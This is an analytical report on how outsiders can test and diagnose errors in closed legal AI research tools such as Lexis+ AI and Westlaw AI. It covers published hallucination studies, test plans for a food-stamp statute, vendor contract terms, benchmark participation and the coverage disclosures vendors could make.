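In one comparison, the team ran GPT-5.4 with three different frameworks for organizing its steps. Process errors occurred in 46% of runs with LawThinker, which was designed for legal work, and in 60% and 67% of runs with the two general-purpose frameworks. Errors about the law occurred in about 90% of runs with all three. A language model judged the errors, and the rates are high partly because the team chose many of the questions for their difficulty. Even so, the comparison suggests that a better-organized search process can leave an agent's rate of errors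 about the law almost unchanged.

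## What an outsider can infer from a closed tool's outputs

Someone testing Lexis+ AI or Westlaw AI from outside cannot inspect the corpus or logs, but can change the question and compare the answers. The corpus presumably stays the same between questions, so if a law missing from one answer appears in another, a gap in the corpus probably did not cause the omission. A law that never appears is harder to interpret, because it may be missing from the corpus or just hard for the tool to find.

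### Comparing searches of the same documents

Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, compared closed legal databases in a similar way before these AI tools existed. Mart ran identical searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, limiting each search to the reported decisions of one jurisdiction so that all six databases covered nearly the same cases. The providers' published coverage dates made it possible to check this. All six had the federal cases from 1933 onward, and only two of the roughly 3,000 results were older.

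Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) describes a study by Mart that ran fifty searches in six legal databases and compared the top ten results from each. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's results, and about 7% appeared in all six. Mart judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant, compared with 57% of Lexis Advance's and about 40% for each of the other four.

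Different search methods thus produced mostly different results from the same material. If one survey tool finds a law that another misses, the miss alone is weak evidence of a gap in the second tool's corpus. Mart looked only at the top ten results, so a case missing from one list might have ranked eleventh. Comparing tools this way also requires knowing that their collections match, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters publishes enough about its survey tool to show this.

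### What citations and source lists reveal

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tried to trace errors in closed AI tools to their likely causes. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4 without documents. These were general research questions, many about court decisions, and the tools answered them in a chat window. The study did not test a fifty-state survey feature.

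The team registered the questions publicly before the test, so it could not later pick only the ones the tools got wrong. It ran them between March and May 2024. LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool, so the error rates describe products that have changed.

Magesh and colleagues scored each answer for correctness and groundedness. An answer was correct if it was factually accurate and relevant to the question. A correct answer was grounded if its key statements cited legal sources that supported them and applied to the question, misgrounded if a cited source did not support the statement or did not apply, and ungrounded if the key statements had no citations. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

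| Tool | Correct and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% |

All three commercial tools listed the documents their search had passed to the model, so the team could compare what the model received with what it wrote. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI's search returned a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term, and the model relied on it. Westlaw's tool retrieved the right case but wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, so the model had misread it.

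| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and they add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. The counts are small. Lexis+ AI gave 34 hallucinated answers, so 47% is about 16 answers, and the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 63%. Still, the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw on poor retrieval is large enough that it is probably not due to chance. The labels also required judgment. A second reviewer agreed with 85% of the outcome labels in a sample of 48 answers but did not check the cause labels.

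The team could not use the source lists to trace each error to a single point of failure, because the lists identified documents but not the passages the model received. For example, when asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI answered with a case about deadlines in tax court. The model may have received an excerpt that did not show which court the case was about, or it may have failed to use that information. The team also copied the lists by hand and did not record them consistently.

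The list of sources below an answer can reveal more than the citations within it. Westlaw's tool correctly described a doctrine that lets courts of equity decide related legal claims, then added an exception without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues found the exception's wording in a Missouri case listed below the answer. Without that list, a reader might have assumed that the model invented the exception. The state's supreme court had overruled the case on that point, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw adds citations after the model has written its answer and suppresses those to overruled cases.

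"Hallucination-Free?" has no row for gaps in the corpus in its table of error causes. It assumes that the Lexis and Westlaw tools had access to every document needed to answer the questions. This assumption is reasonable for Supreme Court decisions but much weaker for an obscure section of a state code, and missing documents could have caused some of the errors classified as poor retrieval. The paper does attribute Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers to limited coverage. Thomson Reuters had disclosed that this tool searches only practice guides written by its own lawyers, so the researchers knew that it lacked most primary law.

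### Why omissions are harder to diagnose than false positives

A false positive usually comes with a citation that a tester can read. Lexis+ AI wrongly answered that Tennessee has an alternative base period for people who have not earned enough, citing section 50-7-218. That section requires the state to use the last four completed quarters, but only to avoid counting the same quarter in two benefit years. The search had found a passage with matching words, but the model failed to apply the condition attached to them.

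Westlaw AI made the same mistake for Louisiana and Mississippi, but probably for a different reason. Its two answers describe an alternative base period in almost identical sentences, yet the sections it cited define only the regular base period and set other eligibility rules. The wording therefore probably came from the prompt or the model itself.

An omission gives the tester little evidence of its cause. When Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list of states that can deduct food-stamp debts, the only clue was the phrase "as identified in the search results", which introduced the list. This suggests that Alabama's section was not among those results. But a model can write such a phrase regardless of what the search returned. Even if the section was missing from the results, the tester can't tell from the phrase whether the search failed to find it or the corpus didn't contain it.

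A tool's citations can show which texts it searches, even when its answers are wrong. Afane and colleagues print a Westlaw AI answer to a question about voluntary contributions. The answer cites an irrelevant Utah regulation on what happens to an employer's tax rate when one business acquires another. The citation still suggests that the tool searches at least some state regulations, as Thomson Reuters advertises. A tester could build a partial list of a tool's corpus by collecting every provision it has cited. A section number alone is not enough, because models sometimes invent section numbers or reproduce them from their training data, so the tester also needs a quotation or some other detail that matches the provision's text.

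### Fifty states at once or three at a time

Lexis+ AI could survey all states at once or answer for up to three states. Afane and colleagues compared the two modes' answers on whether states exclude elected officials, members of the National Guard, and people in policymaking or advisory positions from unemployment insurance. Each of the three questions covered eight states, and 12 of the 24 answers differed between the modes.

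| Excluded group | Unchanged | "No" in the fifty-state mode, "yes" in the three-state mode | "Yes" in the fifty-state mode, "no" in the three-state mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 7 of 8 | none | Nevada |
| National Guard | 1 of 8 | Alaska, Arkansas, Georgia, Nebraska, Nevada, Washington | Montana |
| Policymaking positions | 4 of 8 | Alaska, Nevada | Florida, Nebraska |

The three-state mode's higher accuracy, 83% against 66%, means 20 right answers instead of 16. Changing a yes-or-no answer either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the 12 changes must include eight corrections and four new mistakes to produce a net gain of four. Afane and colleagues do not report which changes were corrections. But only four answers changed from "yes" to "no", so at least four of the eight corrections must have been changes from "no" to "yes".

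If both modes search the same corpus, missing coverage is an unlikely cause of the eight answers that changed from "no" to "yes". The tool found Alaska's National Guard exclusion in one mode, so the exclusion would also have been available in the other. LexisNexis has not confirmed that the modes share a corpus, though it has no obvious reason to keep two.

The more serious objection is that the tool may have guessed. The correct answer was "yes" for 17 of the 24, so a tool that answered "yes" more often would tend to gain accuracy without finding any new law. The three-state mode did give four more "yes" answers than the fifty-state mode. Citations could settle the matter, since the text of any exclusion quoted in an answer must have come from somewhere, but Afane and colleagues print none for these answers.

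Magesh and colleagues note that the same question may get a different answer each time, because language models often choose their words partly at random. If Lexis+ AI found Alaska's law on one run and missed it on another by chance, the law was still in the corpus, but asking about fewer states may not have made any difference. If each of the 12 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur about 39% of the time. Six of the eight changes to "yes" also came from one question, so a single poor fifty-state answer about the National Guard could account for most of them.

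A tester could separate these explanations by asking each question five times in each mode on the same day and saving the citations. Suppose the tool answered "yes" for Alaska in all five three-state runs and "no" in all five fifty-state runs. If the mode made no difference, five "yes" and five "no" answers would split this way only once in 252 times. To check for guessing, the tester would include several states known to lack the exclusion. If the three-state mode also answered "yes" for most of those, its extra "yes" answers would be weak evidence of coverage.

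Some evidence from other products suggests that surveys of many states are harder. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a 14-point drop in accuracy on fifty-state surveys in tests of tools from July 2025. Those questions may also have been harder in other ways. Even if repeat runs confirmed that Lexis+ AI does better with three states, the cause could be a limit on the number of passages per state or a model that drops states while writing a long list.

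### Asking for a provision that exists

In a known-item test, the tester picks a provision they have already read and asks the tool to produce it. Finding the provision through the platform's ordinary search box shows only that LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters has the text somewhere. The AI feature may search a separate index that leaves out some titles or uses an older copy. Failing to find it through the ordinary search is more informative, because the AI feature is unlikely to include a law that the rest of the platform lacks.

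The tester has to query the AI feature itself, for example by asking for the exact wording of a section by its number. An accurate quotation of a long or unusual passage is strong evidence that the feature can access the section. A correct summary is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the statute in training. A working link alone is also weak evidence, because the software may add links after the model has written its answer.

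A request for a statute section by number can fail even if the tool's sources include that section. A search that compares meanings may handle a bare number badly, and a survey feature may expect a topic. The tester can try again with the section's title, and then with a sentence from its text. If these also fail, a gap in coverage is more likely but still unproven.

Asking a tool about things that do not exist helps show how far to trust its correct answers. Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. On the 22 questions with false premises, Lexis+ AI hallucinated four times and Westlaw's tool five times. A tester can similarly ask about a section number that no state has used. If the tool confidently describes that section, its descriptions of real sections are poor evidence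 of what it searched.

A successful known-item test establishes that the tool covered one statutory section on the day of the test. The tool may still miss that section when a user asks an ordinary question, because the tester supplied a clue that the user would not have.

### Rewording the question

Lexis+ AI omitted Alabama, West Virginia and Arizona. A search limited to unemployment chapters could explain the omission of Alabama, whose food-stamp rule is in a chapter on new hires. It would not explain the omission of West Virginia, because the West Virginia Code's *Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits* is in the chapter on unemployment compensation. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Recovery of uncollected overissuance of food stamp coupons; definitions* allows the same deduction.

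All three laws use the term "food stamp", but the benchmark question uses "SNAP". A tester could repeat the question with the older term and change nothing else. If Lexis+ AI then cited the Alabama section on every run, that would rule out a coverage gap and make the original wording the likely problem. If the results stayed the same, the tester would learn less, because the software may already add "food stamp" as a synonym before it searches.

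Reading the laws that the tool did find would also help. If the Maine and Vermont statutes use the newer name and most of the missed ones use the older name, vocabulary would be a good explanation for the whole pattern. The statutes are public, so an outsider can make this comparison without access to Lexis+ AI.

When a tester rewords a question using a statute's language, that language may reappear in the answer even if the tool hasn't found the statute, as probably happened when Westlaw AI's sentences about Louisiana and Mississippi repeated its prompt. The tester should therefore ask the same reworded question about a state without the law, such as Alaska. If the tool answers "yes" for both states, it may only be repeating the question.

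To help distinguish search errors from reading errors, the tester can also reword the question to ask the tool to quote the relevant law before answering "yes" or "no". If it quotes Alabama's food-stamp section and still answers "no", the model had the text and misread it. If it quotes only the state's rule on child-support debts, the food-stamp section probably did not reach the model.

### Testing how current the corpus is

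A tester can check for outdated law by asking about a recently amended section where the old and new versions give different answers. Very recent changes, such as last month's amendments, are especially useful because the model's training data probably does not include them, so a tool that describes one correctly almost certainly retrieved the new text.

One quoted section usually gives only a rough date for a tool's copy of a state's code. If a tool quotes Alabama's food-stamp section with the word "director", as in the 2016 Code of Alabama, it is using an old copy. If it quotes "secretary", it could be using the 2023 code or the current text, since the 2026 code has the same word. Checking several sections amended in different months would narrow the range, but only for Alabama. Publishers may update each state's code on a different schedule, so a full check would need recent amendments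 from all fifty states.

An outsider cannot infer from an outdated answer that a tool's corpus is outdated, because the tool may retrieve current documents and still misstate the law. Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had ended it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discuss the Court's reversal, and one mentions the overturning of Roe v. Wade in its title.

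Outdated law can also come from the model's training data. LLRX describes how OpenAI's o3 model, on a law school exam, applied a rule about deference to federal agencies that the Supreme Court had overruled in June 2024. The model's training data ended in May 2024.

A link may open the platform's current text even though the tool wrote its summary from an older copy, so an auditor can't assume from the link that the summary is current. If the summary and the linked section disagree on a detail that has changed, the tool may have used an outdated copy, or the model may have misread the current text.

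### Comparing a closed tool's misses with an open search

A tester can gauge how hard each provision is to find by running the same question through an open search system on the published codes and recording how highly it ranks the right section in each state. If the closed tool mostly misses sections that the open system also ranks low, poor search is a good explanation. If it misses sections that the open system ranks first, and these share a state, a chapter or a recent date, the tool's corpus is a more likely cause.

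Missing state codes cannot fully explain the published results for Lexis+ AI. If the only problem were that LexisNexis had left out whole state codes, the tool would miss the same states every time, and the share it found would be roughly similar across questions. Instead, it found 60% of the states the Labor Department lists as having self-employment assistance but only about 11% of those listed as having food-stamp deductions. Either missing chapters or poor search could explain the results.

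The overlap between the tools' results is weak evidence that Lexis+ AI found only the easiest laws. On voluntary contributions, STARA and Westlaw AI also found all eight states that Lexis+ AI named, but those two systems both found 22 of the 28 states on the Labor Department's list. Eight states picked at random from the 28 would all be among those 22 about 10% of the time.

Comparisons with an open tool are also limited because, as Mart's results show, different search methods find different things. A section that is easy to find with one system may be hard to find with another. An open search can confirm that a provision exists and is in force, which helps the tester catch mistakes in the answer key, but it cannot show whether the closed tool's corpus contains that provision.

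### A test plan for Alabama's food-stamp provision

These tests are most useful together. The plan below is for the current LexisNexis survey feature and assumes that the tester has access to it and that both modes are still available. It could show whether the feature now finds Alabama's section 25-11-14, but it could not prove why the older version missed it.

The tester first confirms that the section is in force and appears in the platform's ordinary search. The tester then uses West Virginia as a comparison, because its law also contains the term "food stamp" but is in the unemployment chapter. Alaska has no such law, so the tester uses it to check whether the tool is guessing.

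| Request to the survey feature | If the feature cites and quotes section 25-11-14 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The original SNAP question for all fifty states | The feature has changed, or the earlier miss was partly random | Gives a baseline for the other requests |
| The same question for Alabama, West Virginia and Alaska | The section is in the corpus, and the fifty-state mode loses it | All causes remain possible |
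| The question with "food stamp" instead of "SNAP", in both modes | The section is in the corpus, and the wording matters | A gap is somewhat more likely |
| A request for section 25-11-14 by number, with its exact wording | The feature can reach the section | The section may be absent, or the search may handle numbers badly |

Testing both wordings in both modes matters because the effects of wording and mode can combine. The feature might find the section with "SNAP" when it searches three states, but only with "food stamp" when it searches fifty.

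Two nearby provisions help interpret a failure. The first is the Code of Alabama's *Deduction of child support obligations* (2006), which is in the unemployment chapter and uses much of the same language. If the feature cites only that section, its search has found a provision on deductions from unemployment benefits, but for child support instead of excess food stamps. The second is the statement of purpose in the chapter on new hires, available on Justia, which says that people should repay excess food stamps through deductions from their unemployment benefits. If the feature quotes this statement, at least part of the chapter is in the corpus, and the omission of section 25-11-14 is more likely to be a search problem. The tester can check more directly whether the corpus includes the chapter by asking about Alabama's directory of new hires.

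Finally, the tester pastes the full section into the question and asks whether it authorizes the deduction. This imitates the oracle test that developers run on open systems. The section has fewer than 2,000 characters, so it would fit within the limit Afane and colleagues had in Lexis, but not Westlaw's. An answer of "no" would show that the model misreads the law even when it has the text. If the tool answers "yes", that would show it can read the section alone, but not that it would do so among passages from fifty states.

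With the question about the directory and the pasted section, the plan has seven requests, since the "food stamp" question goes to both modes. Five runs of each would produce 35 answers. Five runs can reveal a large difference between two requests, but they can't establish that the feature never finds the section. If it had a 45% chance of finding the section on each run, it would miss five times in a row about 5% of the time. Thirty consecutive misses would put its chance of finding the section on each run below about 10%.

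The result could still be inconclusive. Suppose the feature quotes other parts of the chapter on new hires, finds West Virginia's law when asked with the same wording, and reads Alabama's section correctly when the tester pastes it in, but never retrieves that section on its own. The section might be missing from the index, or the software might have split or labeled it in a way that hides it from every search the tester tried, and only LexisNexis could check the index to find out.

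## Who gets access, on what terms, and whether a test can be repeated

The test plan for Alabama's food-stamp provision requires only 35 answers, so one person could enter the questions by hand. That person still needs an account, and the vendors decide who can have one and what users may do with it.

### Getting an account

According to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), Thomson Reuters turned down several requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to AI-Assisted Research, its research chatbot in Westlaw. The team tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Thomson Reuters provided the Westlaw tool only after the first results came out and critics objected to its omission.

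Universities have since had better access to at least one product. In law schools, LexisNexis gave Lexis+ AI with Protégé to faculty first, in January 2025, according to CRIV Blog's *CRIV LexisNexis Semiannual Update* (2025). But school accounts are for academic work, and LexisNexis warns in its law school terms that students and faculty who use their IDs for commercial purposes risk losing them. A professor who tested the tool for a paper probably could not run the same test for a law firm choosing between products.

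A firm can't easily hire an outside company to test a tool either. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) bar external professional service providers from having a login. Contractors may have one only for work they do exclusively for the subscriber.

Once auditors have an account, the number of requests they must enter depends on the mode. A survey tool answers for all fifty states at once, so the benchmark's 40 question types take about 40 requests. In Lexis's three-state mode, the same questions take about 680 requests, and running each five times would take 3,400. This may be why Afane and colleagues compared the two modes on only 24 answers, though they do not give a reason or describe how they entered their questions.

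Software could type in the questions if the vendors allowed it. Reading the answers would still take longer, because five runs of the full benchmark produce more than 8,000 state answers per tool, many with citations to check.

### What the contracts allow

LexisNexis's current terms took effect on June 5, 2026, after the Stanford test. They prohibit access by "scripted or any other automated means" without written permission. A separate clause prohibits outside AI agents from logging in or submitting queries, so a tester cannot use one to enter questions either.

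The clauses on permitted use, access, product changes and liability do not mention benchmarking or the publication of test results. Several of them could still affect a test:

- Users may not try to "derive" the "methodology" behind the service. Counting wrong answers probably doesn't do that. Rewording questions to find out how the search works comes closer, so the tests that could explain an error carry more contractual risk than those that only measure the error rate.
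- Users may give LexisNexis material to an outside AI model only for incidental work. Sending it thousands of retrieved passages to grade could count as "systematic" use, even if a person pasted in each one.
- Users may not keep copyrighted material for more than 90 days, except for legal or regulatory compliance. LexisNexis does not claim ownership of AI answers as such, but it keeps its rights in any copyrighted text within them, which could include editors' notes.

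The last clause could make it harder to keep a complete record of a test. The risk is smaller for a survey that quotes only statutes than for one that reproduces annotations.

Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) prohibit customers from scraping the company's data or connecting it automatically to other software without written permission. The clauses on use, confidentiality and liability do not mention benchmarking, but the terms define the company's property to include "performance information" derived from a customer's use of its services. Customers may not publish that property unless the agreement allows it. The definition could cover a table of error rates if read broadly, although it may be meant for technical usage data.

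The 2023 terms also require each party to get consent before using the other's name, with narrow exceptions. Read literally, this clause would require a customer to get permission before naming Westlaw in a published test. Thomson Reuters has since replaced this version, and its *Customer Contracting Hub* dates the latest update to its US terms September 1, 2026. A tester would need to check whether the current terms still contain these clauses.

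Thomson Reuters has two newer documents specifically about AI, the *AI Usage Policy* (2026) and the *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026). Neither has a clause on benchmarking or publishing results. The product terms give customers ownership of the answers they generate, apart from any Thomson Reuters material in them, which makes it harder to argue that publishing those answers is forbidden. However, the policy allows the AI features to be used only for their "intended use", and asking trick questions to test them may fall outside that.

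Thomson Reuters may use customers' questions and answers to evaluate its tools, though not to train generative models without a separate agreement. A tester who repeats the same questions every year therefore can't rule out that the company has seen them and fixed those particular failures. Keeping some questions back for later rounds would help detect this. If the tool improved on the old questions but not on the new ones, the score on the old questions would no longer represent its general performance.

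### How the companies answered the 2024 study

Thomson Reuters first objected to the choice of product, telling the legal technology site Artificial Lawyer that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research in statutes and court decisions (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). LawSites agreed in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the comparison with Lexis+ AI was "by no means" fair. The objection was sound, but Thomson Reuters had caused the problem by refusing access to the right product.

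LexisNexis used the comparison in its marketing, promoting Lexis+ AI's lead over Ask Practical Law AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. But Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, disputed the error rate for Lexis+ AI. He told Artificial Lawyer that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", without giving a figure.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a hallucination. Pfeifer said the company's promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" meant that a user could follow each link to the source. The Stanford team also counted an answer as a hallucination if the source was real but did not support the statement, so a tool whose links all worked could still be found to hallucinate.

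After the Stanford team tested AI-Assisted Research and found it accurate on 42% of questions, Thomson Reuters changed its argument. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote on the company's blog that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Thomson Reuters had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the tool scored lower in the Stanford test because the test included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

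Dahn did not specify which types. Removing the 22 questions with false premises, an obvious candidate, would not close the gap. AI-Assisted Research gave correct, grounded answers to about 85 of the 202 questions. Even if all 85 were among the remaining 180, its accuracy would be only 47%. If a more generous grader also accepted every answer that the Stanford team marked incomplete, its accuracy would be about 66%, because the tool hallucinated on about 62 of those 180 questions.

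A different mix of questions could still explain the rest. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of routine questions and 25% of hard ones. It would score 90% if 93% of the questions were routine, but 42% if only 24% were. A buyer who mostly asks routine questions would learn more from the higher figure. But Dahn's post includes neither the questions nor the grading standard, so a buyer cannot tell whether the internal test resembles their own work.

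*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) argues that a count of errors leaves out how much harm they do. The point is reasonable for answers that a lawyer can quickly check and reject. It is less reassuring for surveys, where an omitted state gives the lawyer nothing to check.

These replies concern research chatbots and apply only partly to the 2026 test. Afane and colleagues used the products that the two companies sell for surveys, so the first objection does not apply. Their topics came from the Labor Department's tables and were realistic. The true-or-false wording is less typical of what a lawyer would type, and Thomson Reuters could fairly object to it. But the company measured its 90% figure on a different tool, so that figure is not evidence about AI Jurisdictional Surveys.

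Thomson Reuters also proposed a consortium to develop shared benchmarks, and told Artificial Lawyer that definitions should be set "in partnership with those working in the industry". This could prevent mistakes such as testing the wrong product, but would also give vendors a say in what counts as an error. The company has since built its own benchmark, CoCoBench, which it describes as hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, with a fixed core set to track performance over time (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

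### The Vals AI study and its missing vendors

The testing company Vals AI works with vendors' permission. For *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, it put 200 questions about US law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Law firms wrote the questions and model answers. As a baseline, lawyers at another firm answered the same questions without generative AI.

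At least two lawyers or librarians graded each answer without knowing which product had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and readiness to share for 10%. An entirely correct and readable answer with no sources would therefore score 60%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

Vendor cooperation made the testing much easier. Vals AI submitted questions automatically to every product but one, and asked each question at least three times. But the access was temporary. Near the end of grading, the team found a mistake in one question and had to drop that question because the vendors had already closed their connections.

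Fourteen questions covered more than one jurisdiction, and scores on them averaged 14 points lower than on the rest. Only one question asked for a fifty-state survey, though LLRX described the drop as one on fifty-state surveys. On that question, Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi summarized a secondary source that did not cover every state, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave complete, correct answers but cited few authoritative sources.

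One question is not enough to rank the products on surveys. Vals AI also used plain prompts rather than special workflows, and it expects a workflow designed to search all fifty states would do much better. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI Jurisdictional Surveys or the Lexis survey feature, which are workflows of that kind.

Neither company took part in the Vals AI benchmark. Their spokespeople told LawSites that they had not opted in but gave no reason (*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). vLex agreed to enter its tool Vincent, then withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public.

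Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. In its first study, in February 2025, vendors also chose which of the seven tasks to enter. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters entered four tasks and beat the human lawyers on all of them. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from every task except legal research, which Vals AI had postponed to a later study.

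A right to withdraw can raise the published scores even if every grade is fair. Suppose ten tools are equally good and each would average 75% over many tests. On a test of 200 questions, chance typically moves a score by about three percentage points. If every vendor that scores below 75% withdraws, about five tools remain, and their published average is about 77.4%. That error of about 2.4 points is large for a study where the four AI products were only four points apart.

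Selection can also happen before the test, because a vendor with its own accuracy data can enter only the tasks on which it expects to do well. The lowest-ranked product in the published results for a task may then be better at it than several products that were not entered.

The absent products are not necessarily poor. A market leader gains little from beating three small competitors and could lose a lot by finishing behind them, so it might stay out even with a good product. A small company has the opposite incentive. Alexi used its participation in marketing and pointed out that some competitors had opted out. Vals AI could reduce the problem by requiring vendors to commit before they see their scores, though fewer might then take part.

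Researchers who can use an ordinary subscription, as the Stanford team could, can test the market leaders even if the vendors do not volunteer, but they may be unable to automate their queries. Vals AI was able to automate its queries but did not test the market leaders.

*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that Vals AI planned to automate more of its process to test more often, while keeping people involved in scoring. Of the independent 2026 tests discussed earlier, only the Stanford test scored the two commercial survey tools.

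### Why a score expires

LexisNexis reserves the right to change its services and their content without notice. Thomson Reuters' 2023 terms also allowed changes to a service, as long as its fundamental nature stayed the same. A published score may therefore not apply to the current version of a product.

A vendor can update its tool even during a test. Pfeifer said that LexisNexis released a new version of its retrieval system in late April 2024, partway through the Stanford team's testing, and that the new version addressed many of the problems the study reported. The team's score for Lexis+ AI could reflect the old system, the new one or a mixture.

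The products have kept changing. LexisNexis (2025) announced a set of AI agents for Protégé, including one that divides complex questions into smaller tasks and one that reviews the final answer. In 2026, LexisNexis added a suite of legal plugins from Anthropic and reported that its collection was growing by four million documents a day. The announcements do not mention the survey feature, so customers cannot tell whether any of these changes affected it.

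The language model Thomson Reuters uses may vary. Computing's *Frankly we're a bit lucky* reports that the company uses its own legal model as well as GPT, Gemini and Claude, partly to protect against outages. In *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, Hron and Schwarz (2026) then announced another in-house model, due to launch later that summer.

Suppose someone repeats the Stanford test and finds that Lexis+ AI's recall has risen from 0.29 to 0.50. The tool might have a better language model, missing laws might have been added to the corpus, or LexisNexis might have changed the hidden instructions so that the tool answers "yes" more readily. Changing the instructions this way would probably raise false positives too, but a better model could offset that increase, and the tester would see only the combined result.

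The law also changes, but Hariri and Ho's answer key is fixed at 2023. If 3% of its 1,647 answers were now out of date, about 49 would be wrong, which could shift an unchanged tool's measured accuracy by up to three points. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring only questions where the state's law has not changed, but an outsider still cannot hold the model, the corpus or the hidden instructions constant.

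Random variation between runs can also look like a product change. If two runs on the same day disagree on 10% of answers and two runs six months apart disagree on 12%, most of the 12% is probably ordinary variation. Without the same-day comparison, a tester might attribute all of it to an update.

Old results still circulate. LLRX calls people who cite the 2024 Stanford figures against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because the tools have improved so much. The figures are too old to describe current products, but only a new test of a particular product can show how much it has improved. Even a new test is out of date by the time it appears. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* expected vendors to complain about the three months between Vals AI's July tests and its October report.

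### What a repeatable test must record

Because the vendor can replace a product at any time, nobody can rerun an old test exactly. With a good record of the test, though, others can ask the new version the same questions and compare the answers. The table shows what the two most recent studies published.

| Item | Afane and colleagues | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the queries | Not given | First three weeks of July 2025 |
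| Product version | Not given | Product names |
| Method of entry | Not given | Automated, with one exception |
| Mode | All states at once in Lexis+ AI; 24 answers also in three-state mode | Single prompts, no special workflows |
| Exact prompts | 2 of the 40 shortened Westlaw prompts | A sample |
| Full answers | Selected examples | Selected examples |
| Runs per question | Not given | At least three |

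The missing dates are the most serious gap in the Stanford record. Without them, nobody can match the scores to a product release or tell which version of a state's law the tools should have reported. The missing prompts matter most for Westlaw AI, because another tester would shorten each question's context differently.

If a vendor does not display a version number, the tester can record the product name, account type and any model name on the screen. Recording the time of day is also useful because LexisNexis warns that its AI services may perform worse while it moves them to a backup location during an outage, so a cluster of odd answers within one hour might have a technical cause.

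For survey tools, the record should also include the states selected and any changes the software made to the question. Lexis suggests a refinement before it runs a survey, so two testers who type the same words run different searches if they accept different refinements. The record should note timeouts too, because a scorer could otherwise conclude that a state has no such law when its results never loaded.

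The full answers are the most useful part of the record, because other people can score them again. If the Stanford team saved each tool's answers, it could rescore both commercial tools on the 135 questions it corrected only for STARA, without running another query.

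## What vendors would have to disclose, and what each disclosure would settle

Only LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have the facts that would explain an error, however carefully testers record their questions and the answers. The easiest way for the vendors to share these facts is probably to list the laws a tool searches. The hardest is to provide a test connection that lets an auditor choose what the language model reads.

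A tool's recall depends on the probabilities of coverage (*c*), retrieval (*r*), answering "yes" with the provision (*g*) and answering "yes" without it (*u*). Each disclosure helps to measure at least one of these probabilities or shows when an old measurement no longer applies.

### A coverage list

A coverage list names every jurisdiction and code title in the corpus and gives the date to which each text is current. Vendors should be able to produce one with little effort, because their software has to load the codes from somewhere and they need to know when to replace them.

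A tester can use the list to measure *c*. The tester takes the provisions behind the "yes" answers in the answer key and counts how many the corpus contains in their current version. Someone must first find those provisions, which Afane and colleagues have begun to do.

The list of statutory sources has to be detailed, because an entry such as "Code of Alabama, all titles" would not reveal a missing chapter. Section counts for each chapter would reveal most gaps, and a lookup page where users enter a citation and see the date of the tool's copy would reveal the rest.

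An auditor can check the list by drawing 100 sections at random from the official codes. If the vendor shows that all 100 are in the index, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 3% of the codes' sections are missing. With 300 sections, the limit falls to 1%. The vendor has to freeze the index before the auditor draws the sample, or it could add any missing sections afterward. The sample should also come from the field of law that matters to the buyer, since a 3% gap across all codes could include every section on one subject.

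Even a perfect list of what the corpus contains would not measure *r*, *g* or *u*. If the list showed that *c* was close to 1 for Lexis+ AI, gaps in the corpus could no longer explain the tool's recall of 0.29, but poor search or misreading still could.

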